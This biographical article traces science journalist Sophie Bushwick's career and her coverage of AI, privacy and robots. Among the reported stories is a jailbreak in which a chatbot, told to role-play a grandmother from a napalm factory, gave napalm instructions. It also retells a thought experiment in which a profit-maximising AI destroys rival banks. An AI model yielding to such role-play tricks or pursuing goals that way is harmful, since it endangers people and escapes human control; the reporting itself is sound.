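# Sophie Bushwick: career in science and technology journalism

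## Education and jobs, from physics student to freelance editor

Sophie Bushwick is an American science and technology journalist and editor who works in New York. She studied physics and entered journalism in 2011 through a fellowship that places scientists in newsrooms. She was later senior editor at the US magazine Popular Science, technology editor at Scientific American and senior news editor at the British weekly New Scientist. She has worked freelance since autumn 2025.

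Bushwick's job titles are easy to establish from the short biographies that magazines and broadcasters published, but these almost never give the month in which a job began or ended. Most of the dates therefore have to come from her bylines and from the titles that radio hosts gave her on air. A byline doesn't prove that she had a staff job, and bylines leave out the stories she assigned or edited, which are much of an editor's work.

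### A physics degree and a summer fellowship

Bushwick has a bachelor's degree in physics from Carleton College, a liberal arts college in Minnesota, according to *Sophie Bushwick*, her staff biography at New Scientist. The biography gives no graduation year but lists her as a 2011 AAAS Mass Media Fellow. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) runs the fellowship, which places people trained in science at a media outlet for a summer. The American Physical Society (APS), the professional body for US physicists, sponsored two fellows a year at the time, and in 2011 they were Bushwick and Helen Chappell.

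Bushwick chose journalism when the other physics majors were applying to graduate school. In *Science Journalist Shares Her Love of Physics*, an essay for the society's newspaper APS News, Bushwick (2011) traces the choice to a small annoyance. When she named her major, people told her how smart she must be and that they could never understand physics. At first she took this as a compliment, but after hearing it often enough she decided that they were disparaging the subject. She began to answer with whatever concept she had learned last, hoping to win them over, and she saw journalism as another way to do this. It also mattered to her that a science writer can move between topics, while a researcher has to specialise.

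She was writing for the organisation that had sponsored her summer, so the cheerful tone is to be expected. But the part about breadth fits what she did next, as she never settled into a single subfield and physics soon became a minor part of her work.

The fellowship took her to Scientific American, where she worked for the website, although she had first assumed she would work for the printed magazine. She started her mornings by looking for story ideas. The online staff then met to pitch stories and decide who would do what, before researching and writing them. Besides news articles, she wrote looser blog posts with photos and video, recorded short podcasts full of puns, and put together image galleries, finding the pictures and writing long captions about the science behind them. The galleries were among her favourite assignments. She also posted links to her own and other people's stories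 on Facebook and Twitter, which she counted in the essay as part of the job.

Twenty pieces from that summer are still on her author page at Scientific American. She interviewed an oil analyst about the release of crude from strategic reserves, explained new federal rules on sunscreen, and reported that the British Antarctic Survey had mapped 12 undersea volcanoes. She also reported that a study claiming low IQs for users of Internet Explorer was a hoax. For the magazine's special issue on cities, she compiled existing rankings of US cities by green living, health, air quality and technology into a five-part series. She also wrote about anthropologists at Lehman College in New York who were 3-D printing replicas of fossils.

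By October she had decided to go freelance. In the same essay, Bushwick acknowledged the decline of print but said it was an exciting time to become a writer because writers had more tools than ever. According to the APS editor's note above the essay, only some fellows become journalists after such summers, while others remain scientists who understand the media better.

### Freelance and web work

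The next few years are the least documented. Scientific American continued to publish her after the fellowship. Her author page there lists short physics items from this period on the stretchy behaviour of blood plasma, why internal stress makes Gorilla Glass stronger, and a possible hint of room-temperature superconductivity in graphite powder. A long run of very short podcasts follows.

At Discover, another US popular-science magazine, she wrote brief news posts for the website. Discover's *Content by Sophie Bushwick* fills eight pages at about a dozen headlines a page, or roughly ninety posts. The subjects include self-repairing graphene, a fish with its genitals on its chin, criticism of psychiatry's diagnostic manual from within the field, and what would happen to a baseball game if someone pitched at nearly the speed of light. Discover prints no dates beside the headlines, but one post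 is about the discovery that women wore bras 600 years ago, which was news in July 2012, so she probably wrote at least some of the posts in the year after the fellowship. The volume suggests a regular arrangement rather than occasional commissions, though Discover does not state whether she was on staff.

Scientific American lists Gizmodo, the technology news site, among the outlets where Bushwick previously worked, but doesn't give her title or the years she was there.

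Bushwick has written for Live Science, but there is no sign that she held a job there. Live Science's *Sophie Bushwick* lists mostly short physics reports, including stories on how many drops fly when wet hands clap, how midair collisions between grains feed a sandstorm, and whether a computer from the company D-Wave owes its performance to quantum effects. The first item is a long article, written with five others, on what the 2020 US election would mean for science, health and the environment. By then she was technology editor at Scientific American, not an employee of Live Science.

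By the second half of 2016 she was also a guest on Science Friday, the US public-radio programme about science. In its episode notes from that period, Science Friday twice called her a "science journalist" and once a "science editor", and otherwise gave her no title. None of the notes names an outlet, so they do not show when her first senior editing job began.

### Popular Science

That job was at Popular Science, where she was senior editor. According to *Sophie Bushwick*, a guest biography from Wisconsin Public Radio, she edited the website's do-it-yourself section and produced a section of the print magazine. Unlike in her freelance years, she was now responsible for regular sections, which had to be filled whether or not there was any news.

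Her own stories there match the description. Of the first twenty listed on Popular Science's *Sophie Bushwick* page, fifteen are in the do-it-yourself section or its subsections for life skills and projects. She wrote about building a tabletop catapult, cooking meals in a dishwasher, deep-frying a turkey safely, and preparing for a hurricane. Many of these are service journalism, with some science to explain why the advice works. The other five include a piece on the silly names astronomers give telescopes and a list of the year's most important aerospace innovations, written with Kelsey D. Atherton.

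Her start date is unclear, but she was writing for the section by 2018, when one of her articles previewed that year's Maker Faire, a festival for amateur inventors. She probably left around early 2019, when a later DIY editor, John Kennedy, joined the magazine, according to his Popular Science biography. Popular Science does not describe Kennedy as her replacement, but the timing agrees with the evidence from her next employer.

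### Technology editor at Scientific American

After the run of short podcasts, Bushwick's bylines at Scientific American stop until *Rising High*, a report on brewer's yeast that Jay Keasling's group at Berkeley had engineered to make the compounds found in marijuana. She wrote that the study had come out in the journal Nature on Wednesday. Grens, in *Yeast Engineered to Make Cannabinoids*, a news item on the same study for The Scientist, gives the date as 27 February, which was a Wednesday in 2019. Scientific American then published Bushwick's piece on how France could rebuild Notre Dame after the cathedral burned that April, followed by a steady flow of her technology stories into 2020.

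She therefore probably started the job in early 2019. She could have written the yeast story as a freelancer a few weeks before joining, or joined a few weeks before her first byline.

According to WPR, the job involved running daily technology news coverage, writing, producing podcasts and hosting videos. In September 2022, Bushwick spoke at the Online News Association's annual conference, in a session about the science behind representation in storytelling. The association described her beat as ranging "from digital privacy to jumping robots".

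She held the post until late 2023. On 10 November, host Ira Flatow introduced her as technology editor at Scientific American in Science Friday's *Euclid Telescope’s First Images Unveiled* (2023). She also used the title herself in the Scientific American podcast episode *AI Can Now Read Your Cat’s Pain*. Her author page at the magazine lists only one later item, a year-end selection of an earlier episode about animal communication.

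### New Scientist

Bushwick had accepted a job at New Scientist by late 2023 and probably started it within the next three weeks. In the last days of December, in Science Friday's *The Top Science News Stories of 2023* (2023), the producer Charles Bergquist congratulated her on the new job and told listeners she was about to start it. On 19 January 2024, at the start of Science Friday's *Rhesus Monkey Cloned With Modified Approach Has Survived Into Adulthood* (2024), the host called her senior news editor at New Scientist.

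Bushwick worked from New York for New Scientist, which has its headquarters in London. By her own account, she edited news about science, health and technology, managed reporters, reviewed books, and helped shape a newsletter on mathematics and physics, the subject of her degree. The job covered a wider range of subjects than her job at Scientific American and added direct responsibility for other people's work. Her bylines show less of what she did in these years than in any earlier ones, because most of these duties are not publicly credited to her.

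She still held the post in spring 2025, when Science Friday billed her under that title. She left between late August and mid-October 2025, after a little under two years.

### Freelance again, and the trouble with old biographies

In November 2026, Science Friday described Bushwick as a freelance science journalist and editor based in New York. She had announced the same status in APS News fifteen years earlier, before holding three senior editing jobs.

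Some sources have continued to list jobs Bushwick had already left. In March 2025, more than a year after she moved to New Scientist, WNYC Studios, the podcast arm of New York's public radio station, still listed her as technology editor at Scientific American in *Sophie Bushwick*. The description was correct when written, and presumably nobody updated it. In January 2026, Science Friday still listed her as senior news editor at New Scientist, months after she had left.

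Updated biographies can cause confusion because many sites attach the current version to all of a person's past work there. In the November 2023 episode about the Euclid telescope, for example, Flatow introduces Bushwick as technology editor at Scientific American, but she is now listed as a freelancer in the guest note on the same web page, which she did not become until almost two years later. Scientific American likewise describes her as "formerly the technology editor" beside articles she wrote as a summer fellow in 2011, eight years before she got that job.

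Even a current biography can leave out a job. When Science Friday updated its note to say Bushwick was freelance, it kept New Scientist and Popular Science as her previous employers but dropped Scientific American, where she had spent nearly five years. A host's on-air introduction is better evidence of her job that week than any of these notes.

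## Technology and AI coverage at Scientific American

Bushwick ran the daily technology news and wrote about everything from physics to sustainable design, according to Wisconsin Public Radio. She also seems to have written Scientific American's technology newsletter, since a colleague opened the 20 December 2022 issue, *10 Ways AI Was Used for Good This Year*, with "I'm filling in for Sophie Bushwick today."

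Bushwick shares credit for Scientific American's list of the top ten emerging technologies of 2021, produced with the World Economic Forum. The list included self-fertilising crops, on-demand drug manufacturing and 3-D-printed houses. She also shares credit for the magazine's guide to the 2022 midterm elections, which covered abortion rights, pandemic funding and climate change. The credits don't show which parts she wrote.

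Many of her own stories are interviews with a specialist about something in the news. She wrote a short introduction and ran an edited transcript beneath it. This format is quick to produce, which suits a daily desk, and it attributes technical claims to a named person, but often only the introduction and the questions are in her own words.

AI became Bushwick's main subject in 2023. Sixteen of the 24 items on her author page from February to December of that year are about AI, compared with five of the previous 24, which go back to early 2022.

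### Privacy, security and robots

Bushwick often wrote about what people reveal unintentionally. In 2019 she covered a study showing how easily someone could identify an individual in a supposedly anonymous data set. In 2022 the problem also became a legal one. *Yes, Phones Can Reveal if Someone Gets an Abortion* described people turning to privacy guides to keep their data from companies that sell it, because they could not rely on regulation or industry openness. She returned to the subject that summer, after the US Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade, the 1973 ruling that protected the right to abortion.

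That autumn, during mass protests in Iran, she reported that the government was using internet shutdowns to push people onto a domestic network that it could censor and monitor more easily. Earlier that year, she had covered similar methods in Russia.

Her cybersecurity stories mostly followed large attacks. In May 2021 the operator of the Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the US East Coast, shut it down after a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. Bushwick asked in her story whether banks or subway systems could be next. In December she interviewed an expert about a flaw in Log4J, software that many other programs use to record their activity. The headline described the flaw as "Christmas Come Early" for cybercriminals.

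Her coverage of robots and materials is more cheerful, and many of the designs copy animals. Examples include a robotic gripper from early 2020 that sweats to cool itself and a glass composite from 2021 with the layered structure of mother-of-pearl. But the designers of a jumping robot she covered in spring 2022 ignored the limits of biology, which allowed it to clear a ten-storey building, higher than any animal or earlier machine could jump. She also wrote about the New York police department's failed robot dog, and attributed the public's rejection of it to design, context and timing.

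### AI before ChatGPT

In December 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, published a test of 189 facial-recognition algorithms from 99 developers. Bushwick interviewed Craig Watson, a manager in the agency's image group, for *How NIST Tested Facial Recognition Algorithms for Racial Bias*.

NIST ran the developers' software on its own machines, using more than 18 million photographs of over eight million people. The pictures came from FBI mug shots, visa and immigration applications, and border crossings. NIST tested whether the software could tell if two photographs showed the same person, as a phone does when its owner unlocks it, and whether it could find a face in a database, as the police do. NIST counted false positives, where the software matched two different people, and false negatives, where it missed a true match.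 Many algorithms were 10 to 100 times more likely to misidentify a Black or East Asian face than a white one. In database searches, most algorithms picked wrong images of Black women significantly more often than of other groups.

Watson said that a hundredfold difference was the worst case and that some algorithms showed no gap. He added that for some of the pictures NIST knew only the country of birth, which it used as a stand-in for race. Algorithms from Asian countries did not have the gap for Asian faces, which suggests that more varied training photographs would help, but NIST didn't know what the developers had trained on. The trade publication Biometric Update reported that the most accurate algorithms in the database searches were also the fairest, which the interview only hinted at.

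The line under Bushwick's headline was worded less carefully than Watson's comments. It called some algorithms "up to 100 times better at identifying white faces", but the factor of 100 refers to error rates. For example, an algorithm might wrongly match one in 100,000 pairs of white faces and one in 1,000 pairs of Black faces. Its error rate would be 100 times higher for Black faces, but it would still be right more than 99 per cent of the time for both groups.

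Two months later she covered software that US courts use in decisions on bail, sentencing and parole. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid had tested one such program, COMPAS, on defendants from a Florida county. It predicted who would commit another crime with about 65 per cent accuracy, while participants recruited online, who had no legal expertise, averaged 62 per cent, according to Chicago Booth. A formula using only age and number of past convictions did slightly better than COMPAS. But the participants had learned after each guess whether it was right, and judges rarely get such feedback. A team from Stanford and Berkeley suspected that the feedback had raised the participants' accuracy.

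In *Will Past Criminals Reoffend?* (2020), Bushwick reported that the team had repeated the comparison under more varied conditions and concluded that COMPAS and a similar tool did predict better than people. According to Scientific American's summary of the story, the advantage was slight and did not appear in all circumstances. The psychologist John Monahan told her that six decades of studies had favoured statistics over unaided judgement (reposted in The Lowdown Blog, 2020). She disclosed that Monahan had worked with one of the researchers. She also went back to Equivant, which distributes COMPAS and had objected to the 2018 study's methods, but the company had nothing to add.

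A blog on ethics and psychology misread the result when it reposted part of the story. It wrote in the heading that humans are terrible at predicting and algorithms are worse, but the excerpt directly below showed that algorithms did slightly better than humans.

In August 2022, Bushwick reported in *Algorithm That Detects Sepsis Cut Deaths by Nearly 20 Percent* on a Johns Hopkins University system already in use on hospital wards. It monitored patients' electronic records for signs of sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection that can kill within hours and contributes to one in three deaths in US hospitals. Over two years, the system warned thousands of health workers about high-risk patients, and treatment began nearly two hours sooner. It caught 82 per cent of cases, according to Popular Science, which noted that most earlier studies of medical AI had used historical records instead of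 live patients.

The program left decisions to doctors. It flagged the risk in the patient's record with a list of reasons, and a doctor or nurse then had to check, according to Dmitry Spodarets's summary of the story. Johns Hopkins Medicine said one in every two or three alerts was correct, compared with typically one in ten for some older systems.

Bushwick interviewed the system's developer, Suchi Saria, who had lost a nephew to sepsis. Saria also ran a medical AI company, as Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* noted when quoting the interview, so she had a commercial interest as well as a personal one. The August headline stated that the algorithm cut deaths, but when Bushwick returned to the study in December, she wrote more cautiously that the results "suggest" it did.

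### Ten good uses and an editorial by ChatGPT

*10 Ways AI Was Used for Good This Year* came out on 15 December 2022. Bushwick began by writing that AI "does not have to threaten humans", and she addressed the list to readers still wary of algorithms. One entry describes software that predicts which homes have lead water pipes, and another describes a system that spots land mines in drone footage. The list also includes AlphaFold, a program from Google's DeepMind that had predicted the shapes of about 200 million proteins. A lighter entry describes a language program that condensed wine reviews.

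The list also includes facial recognition for mountain lions but doesn't mention the errors on human faces that she had reported three years earlier. She was listing AI's benefits, so the omission makes sense, but readers can't use the list to judge whether AI did more good than harm that year.

OpenAI had released the chatbot ChatGPT two weeks before. That same month, Bushwick and Madhusree Mukerjee, a senior editor with a doctorate in physics, tried interviewing it. For Scientific American's *ChatGPT Explains Why AIs like ChatGPT Should Be Regulated*, they asked it to write an editorial in the magazine's style on how to regulate ChatGPT. The resulting essay is balanced to the point of emptiness. It proposes that users disclose when they are using ChatGPT, or that companies add safeguards against misuse, and it raises the possibility of a dedicated regulator. It also warns that strict rules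 could stifle innovation, and it concludes that the right level of regulation depends on the risks.

The editors then asked the program about the ethics of its training. It said that the writers whose work it had learned from were not paid, and suggested compensating them or requiring their consent. It agreed that people could use it to produce fake news. When asked how anyone could be sure that its instructions for changing a light bulb were right, it said that language models were unlikely to spread misinformation on purpose but might do so by accident, and that users should check. It listed repetition, odd phrasing and a lack of personal experience as signs of machine-written prose. It produced the line "Listen here, you little weasel" in response to the editors' final request, which was to play a film-noir gangster threatening to take a journalist's job.

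In a short introduction, the editors explained that ChatGPT predicts the next word based on a vast amount of human writing and cannot think for itself, and they asked readers to take its answers "with a grain of salt". Because many replies were long and repetitive, the editors cut them, but they corrected no facts. They interrupted briefly twice, to introduce their follow-up questions and to note, in the answer about light bulbs, that ChatGPT might be contradicting what it had just said.

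At least two of ChatGPT's errors went unremarked. The essay opens by stating that ChatGPT's recent release had sparked a debate about regulation. The model had no information about any such debate, because it was trained before its release and, according to its own output, could not browse the internet. It had produced a typical opening for an editorial. When the editors asked how to distinguish its texts from human ones, most of the answer was about distinguishing human prompts (the text users type in) from machine-written ones.

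The article showed readers how fluent and evasive ChatGPT's writing was in December 2022 better than a description would have. But it is poor evidence of how ChatGPT works, because the program produces statements about itself by the same word prediction as everything else. Bushwick reported in *What the New GPT-4 AI Can Do* that when the computer scientist Jonathan May asked GPT-4, a newer OpenAI model, about itself a few months later, it replied that GPT-4 did not exist and that it was GPT-3. The editors also published only one shortened reply to each question, so readers cannot tell how typical the answers were.

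The joke was not always clear. RightsTech's *ChatGPT Explains Why AIs like ChatGPT Should Be Regulated* (2022) reprinted sentences from the chatbot's essay, and only the headline suggested that a machine had written them. Some of the answers are also out of date, because chatbots can now search the web and repetition is no longer a reliable sign of their prose.

After interviewing ChatGPT, Bushwick next discussed AI with Karen Bakker, a professor at the University of British Columbia who had written a book about using cheap recorders and AI to study animal sounds. In the interview, *How Scientists Are Using AI to Talk to Animals*, published online in February 2023, Bakker describes how researchers in Tel Aviv recorded nearly two dozen fruit bats for two and a half months. Their software matched 15,000 sounds to what the bats were doing on video, such as fighting over food. Both figures are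 in square brackets, so the editors apparently completed or corrected Bakker's answers more than they had ChatGPT's.

Bakker's most striking example is a robot bee. After seven or eight prototypes, a Berlin researcher built one that could enter a hive and perform the waggle dance, which bees use to tell each other where to find nectar. The bees flew to the right place. Bakker adds that this worked only once, and that nobody knows why or how to repeat it. This is weak evidence for Bakker's belief that "we're at the brink of interspecies communication". More recent coverage is more modest. Gizmodo reports that one project has analysed more than 8,000 sperm-whale calls but that humans have yet to work out communication between species. A member of the Earth Species Project, which uses AI to study animal signals, told Nautilus that the technology was "an assistive tool" like the microscope.

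### Generative AI in 2023

*What the New GPT-4 AI Can Do*, from March 2023, is her most detailed story about chatbots. GPT-4 could analyse pictures as well as text, and in a demonstration it turned a sketch of a website into working code. It did well on a simulated bar exam but badly on English literature. May asked it for a phrase whose initials spelled "CUTE LAB NAME" and got a passable one with an extra letter. When he asked for a Petrarchan sonnet, it wrote a Shakespearean one.

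The story gives equal space to GPT-4's flaws. The model still made things up, and May explained that it had no database of answers. Testers kept finding ways around its safeguards, so it might still help someone build a bomb or run a harassment campaign. The writer and scientist Gary Marcus compared such systems to bulls in a china shop. OpenAI would not reveal the model's size or training data, citing competition as well as safety.

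In the story, Bushwick loosely defines "aligned", the word OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman used for the model, as designed to follow human ethics. Researchers more often mean that a system does what its developers or users intend. The story's list of GPT-4's weaknesses also became outdated quickly. By that autumn, ChatGPT could hold spoken conversations, as Leffer and Bushwick told listeners in *The State of Large Language Models*. Today's models do far better on nearly everything in the story.

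Most of her other work on generative AI that year was for the magazine's podcast. In the April episode *What You Need to Know about GPT‑4*, she and Harper described errors that had harmed people. ChatGPT had falsely accused a law professor of sexual harassment and cited a news article that didn't exist, and an Australian man planned to sue over a false claim that he had gone to prison for bribery. Harper and Bushwick also discussed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. Bushwick reported that some AI ethicists said the letter exaggerated the technology's power, and that other researchers said companies should first be more open about training data and errors.

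In May, *Why We're Worried about Generative AI* (Bose and Bushwick) gave the best example of misuse. Someone had told a chatbot to pretend to be a grandmother who used to work in a napalm factory, then asked for a bedtime story about the job. The chatbot gave instructions for making napalm. Bushwick expected people to keep finding such tricks. She also expected AI to take over simple programming and routine news about sports results or markets. She was too cautious about programming, since AI systems now write much more than simple code.

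She also worried about journalism. If search engines answered questions directly, fewer readers would click through to the publications that had done the reporting, and publications might fill the gap with cheap AI-written text, which the search engines would then summarise. She called this the worst case. In the autumn she and Leffer had a small example: Google had shown searchers instructions for melting an egg, taken from an answer that ChatGPT had written for another website.

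*See How AI Generates Images from Text*, a print article by Bushwick, Twombly and Hobbs, covered diffusion models, which make a picture by starting from random visual noise and removing it step by step. Bushwick's introduction mentions copyright disputes and a fake photograph of an attack on the Pentagon that caused a brief dip in the stock market.

She also interviewed the Nobel-winning economist Joseph Stiglitz, who expected AI to destroy more jobs than it created, mainly in routine office work, and suggested retraining and a working week of 30 or 35 hours. Someone had trained ChatGPT on his data, and he judged about half its answers reasonable and three completely wrong. Euronews (2023) reported on the interview that August. Stiglitz made much the same argument in Fortune (2026) two and a half years later.

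### Reporting and personal opinion

Scientific American puts a notice on its opinion articles, such as the one at the end of *Three Easy Ways to Make AI Chatbots Safer* saying that the views are the author's. Bushwick's stories on NIST, GPT-4 and animal communication have no such notice, and neither do the interviews with ChatGPT and Stiglitz. These pieces are reporting, and the opinions in them are those of the people she quotes.

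Bushwick occasionally gives her own opinion. In the introduction to *Unregulated AI Will Worsen Inequality, Warns Nobel-Winning Economist Joseph Stiglitz*, she calls striking Hollywood writers' and actors' fear of being replaced by AI "a reasonable worry", citing one report of thousands of jobs already lost and another estimating that AI could eventually automate hundreds of millions. Stiglitz was less definite than the headline. He said that AI could increase inequality and that good policy might prevent it. The print edition's headline was a question, "Will AI Worsen Inequality?"

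In the May podcast episode, Bushwick said she was "really glad" that lawmakers were moving towards regulation, and she wanted limits on AI and human oversight of it. She doubted that Congress would follow through, because it had previously raised the alarm about data privacy without passing a law. She took seriously AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's warning that the technology might one day displace humanity, but propaganda, scams and lost careers seemed more immediate to her. She was more afraid of people using AI against each other than of it acting on its own.

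Bushwick was more sceptical about machine intelligence. In April she said she did not think models like GPT-4 would turn into artificial general intelligence, meaning AI as flexible and capable as a person, because "there's no mind behind it, just the illusion of one". Her colleague George Musser partly disagreed. In their *Should We Care About AI's Emergent Abilities?*, from the middle of the year, he said some form of general intelligence was definitely in the foreseeable future, though language models would need other components to get there. He described an experiment in which researchers looked inside a model trained on the board game Othello and found that it had built a representation of the board. Bushwick called her thoughts about language models "mixed", but their ability to do things nobody had trained them for consistently impressed her. In the autumn Leffer asked her whether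 the benefits of the new chatbots outweighed the risks, and Bushwick said it was "really hard to say right now".

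## Podcasts, radio and interviews

Bushwick gave most of her opinions about AI in podcast conversations with colleagues. She began recording short podcasts as a summer fellow in 2011, and over the following years she made many that lasted about a minute and summarised a single study, with no room for opinions.

### One-minute podcasts

Bushwick began her episodes of the 60-Second Science series by asking listeners "Got a minute?" and ended by thanking them for it. Scientific American lists fourteen items whose summaries end "Sophie Bushwick reports", nearly all about animals or the human body. One was about people whose breath alcohol readings were 18 per cent higher when they mixed vodka with diet soda instead of regular soda. Another was about moss that came back to life after 1,500 years in the Antarctic permafrost. She still used the kind of puns she had mentioned in her APS News essay,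 such as "engaged in minke business" for the researchers who traced a mysterious "bio-duck" sound in the Southern Ocean to minke whales.

In *Paintings of Sunsets Shed Light on Past Air Quality*, which runs to fewer than 180 words, Bushwick explained that ash and gas from a volcanic eruption scatter sunlight and redden sunsets for a few years, but a painting can preserve the colour for centuries. Researchers digitally photographed old paintings, measured the ratio of red to green along the horizon, and used it to calculate how many particles had been in the air. Their figures matched known eruptions and also showed an increase after the industrial revolution. She named the journal, Atmospheric Chemistry and Physics, and ended with another pun, that great painters "may shed light on past pollution".

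She covered a lot in a minute, but she didn't say how big the study was. She mentioned that artists had painted thousands of sunsets between 1500 and 2000, so a listener could easily assume that the researchers had analysed thousands. According to Gizmodo, they analysed 124 paintings, all by European artists.

Bushwick also left out the researchers' answer to an obvious objection, that painters may use red simply because they like it. They had tested this on the Greek island of Hydra, where they commissioned paintings of sunsets during and after a Saharan dust storm in 2010. The Daily Climate (2014) reported that the colours were warmer when there was more dust in the air. The test was small, covering only one storm, but it is the part of the study that addresses the objection directly. Science News' *Artists’ sunsets may reveal past pollution* described it in one sentence, so Bushwick could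 probably have done the same.

The Daily Climate published its article on 30 March 2014, and the podcast probably dates from about then. Scientific American lists only five later ones, the last on how the smell of male researchers stresses mice and rats, so Bushwick probably stopped making them that year.

### Tech, Quickly

By spring 2023 Bushwick was co-hosting *Tech, Quickly*, a technology version of the magazine's *Science Quickly* podcast. Her co-hosts included Kelso Harper and Tulika Bose, who also produced the show, and the contributing editor George Musser. In the episode with Musser, she introduced *Tech, Quickly* as *Science Quickly*'s "AI-obsessed sister". In the autumn she recorded a *Science Quickly* episode with Leffer.

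Bushwick's author page at Scientific American lists other items from the same year on people who love their chatbots, actors' worries about AI, the Luddites, and the best way to roll a joint. The page doesn't separate podcasts and videos from articles, but judging by the chatty headlines, most of these were probably not articles. Two explainers from 2022, on Iran's surveillance technology and on how prosecutors could use phone data in abortion cases, are probably videos, because the magazine names her as the presenter in both summaries.

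Bose and Bushwick arranged their May 2023 episode around four dangers of generative AI, beginning with false answers. Bushwick said that if someone asked ChatGPT for the population of Mars, it might answer three million, and people would tend to believe it because the program writes with such authority. She expected newer models to make fewer such mistakes but never to stop making them.

The second danger was economic. A chatbot that drafts emails and slides makes an office worker more productive, but Bushwick expected the employer to keep the gains and perhaps cut staff. She thought a publisher might have AI write first drafts and pay a person less to edit them than to write the article, even though editing such drafts can take a lot of effort. She didn't think AI could replace her, but she worried that a company trying to save money might accept mediocre work. She also pointed out that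 only a few rich companies could afford to train the largest models. Meta had made its model LLaMA easy for researchers to study, which helped them look for flaws and biases, but she feared that competition would end such openness.

After a discussion of the threat to search traffic and journalism, Bushwick used the example of a bank to explain the science-fiction scenario in which AI destroys humanity. Someone tells an AI system to maximise the bank's profits, and it works out that the best method is to destroy all the other banks. The system could do this without feelings or malice if it had a badly chosen goal and enough freedom to act.

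The episode had no expert guest. Bose asked the questions a listener might ask, and the producers added recorded clips of Sam Altman and Geoffrey Hinton. Bushwick made predictions herself, which she could leave to a specialist in her written interviews, and she cited no studies for what she said about pay and jobs. The format is livelier than an edited transcript, but a listener has to work out which of her statements are reporting and which are guesses.

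In the April episode, Harper and Bushwick discussed a study in which statements written by ChatGPT influenced people's moral judgements, even though the participants didn't believe they had been swayed. Bushwick compared this with the early days of satellite navigation, when drivers followed directions even on roads they knew. She worried that voters might rely on chatbots in the same way, and noted that this would not require a superintelligent machine.

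Bushwick interviewed Musser about how models had impressed her with skills they had not been trained for, which researchers call "emergent abilities". Musser gave the example of a researcher who asked a model to draw a unicorn. The model had no drawing tool, so it combined what it had learned about unicorns and programming to write graphics code that produced one.

Bushwick then raised the sceptics' argument that such abilities might come straight from the training data. Musser agreed that they were always linked to the data, but said the surprising part was how the models combined it. When she asked how anyone could check, he described researchers switching off some of a network's artificial neurons to see which ability disappeared, much as neuroscientists learn about the brain from strokes. This is the most informative of the three episodes, largely because one of the hosts kept asking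 for evidence.

### Science Friday

Bushwick has appeared on Science Friday since 2016, longer than she has held any job. She usually appears in the weekly news roundup, in which a journalist brings several stories from the week and the host, most often Ira Flatow, asks about each. Most of her early roundups lasted about seven minutes, but by 2020 they were running about twelve.

She was Flatow's guest on 16 October 2020 for Science Friday's *Months Into The Pandemic, Illness Lingers For Some Declared Virus-Free*, in which they discussed six subjects. The first was long COVID, the name patients had given to symptoms that persist after an infection. Bushwick said that about 10 per cent of patients still felt unwell after three weeks and about 5 per cent could be ill for months. She pointed out that 5 per cent, though it sounds small, would mean nearly two million of the 38 million cases worldwide.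 She advised patients to keep a record of their symptoms and doctors to take them seriously.

She was less careful about reinfection. Researchers had proved that about five people in the world had caught the virus twice, and she put the chance at less than one in a million. But she then explained that they could prove it only if someone had sequenced the virus's genome both times, which hospitals had little reason to do. Five was therefore a minimum and couldn't be used to calculate a rate. She acknowledged that there might be unknown cases but still expected them to be extremely rare, whereas by 2022 reinfection was common.

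Another item, on superconductors, also covered research that was later called into question. Researchers had reported a material that conducted electricity without losses at 15°C, though only under pressures like those at the centre of the Earth. Nature retracted the paper in 2022. When Bushwick covered another such claim for Scientific American in early 2023, the headline began with the word "Controversy". A weekly roundup relies on results that are a few days old, which few other scientists have had time to check.

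The two also discussed doctors running for Congress and whether we live in a computer simulation, a question she thought nobody would ever settle. They ended with a space probe that was due to scoop up material from the asteroid Bennu the following Tuesday. The material reached Earth three years later and was among the stories when she returned to Science Friday to review 2023.

Bushwick, by then an editor at New Scientist, was a guest again on 9 May 2025 in Science Friday's *Cuts To NASA And A Fast-Track For Deep Sea Mining* (2025). She discussed the Trump administration's proposal, made a week earlier, to cut NASA's budget by 24 per cent. The plan would take money from science while setting aside billions for sending people to the moon and Mars. Her other topics were as varied as usual and included sinking American cities, the search for natural hydrogen inside mountains, Chinese poetry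 about porpoises, and cicadas turned into loudspeakers. A separate interview with the marine geologist Sandor Mulsow covered the deep-sea mining in the title.

On 31 December 2025, Bushwick and Maggie Koerth, a climate editor at CNN, joined Flatow as guests on Science Friday's *A Look Back At 2025 In Science*. The subjects included federal cuts to research, the record growth of renewable energy, the surge in AI, and space junk. This appears to be Bushwick's most recent appearance on the programme, with none known from 2026.

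Bushwick sometimes hosts Science Friday. She and Kathleen Davis presented the show on 23 February 2024, and Bushwick interviewed Rachel Tobac in *OpenAI’s New Product Makes Incredibly Realistic Fake Videos* (2024) about Sora, which generates video from a written description. Tobac is the head of SocialProof Security and an ethical hacker, someone who attacks systems with permission to find their weaknesses.

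OpenAI had banned violence and celebrity likenesses from Sora's videos. Tobac thought this would not stop much, because an innocent video can mislead people in the wrong context. A clip of hundreds of people queuing in terrible weather breaks no rules, but someone could post it on election day to persuade voters to stay at home. Tobac also doubted that watermarks would help, since people could miss them or crop them out.

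Bushwick noted that people were already passing off clips from video games as real violence, and asked what Sora would let an attacker do that they couldn't do before. Tobac replied that the public had slowly learned to suspect photographs but still tended to trust video, and would take years to adjust. When Bushwick asked about benefits, Tobac suggested classroom videos and cheap tools for people who couldn't otherwise afford to make films, and said those were about the only ones.

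As host, Bushwick mostly kept her views to herself. She came closest to giving an opinion at the end, when she said she would now doubt everything she saw on video calls. Tobac had just described a Hong Kong company that lost $25.6 million to a fake executive on such a call.

Science Friday lists her segments without giving her role, so the list doesn't show whether she was the interviewer or the guest. She probably also conducted the interview in a 17-minute segment on space law from the same winter, which is too long and too narrow for a news roundup. Scientific American's biography of her also mentions frequent television appearances, on CBS, MSNBC and National Geographic among others, but gives no programmes or dates.

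### An interview with Martha Wells

Bushwick interviewed the novelist Martha Wells on video for New Scientist. Wells writes the Murderbot Diaries, about a security robot that hacks the system meant to control it and discovers that it really enjoys watching television. The Cultural Gutter's *I didn’t know how non-neurotypical I was until Murderbot* recommended the interview on 11 May 2025 and quoted New Scientist's summary of it. Wells told Bushwick how she came up with the idea, which she originally meant to be only a short story. The title quotes her remark about what she learned about herself from writing about how Murderbot processes its emotions.

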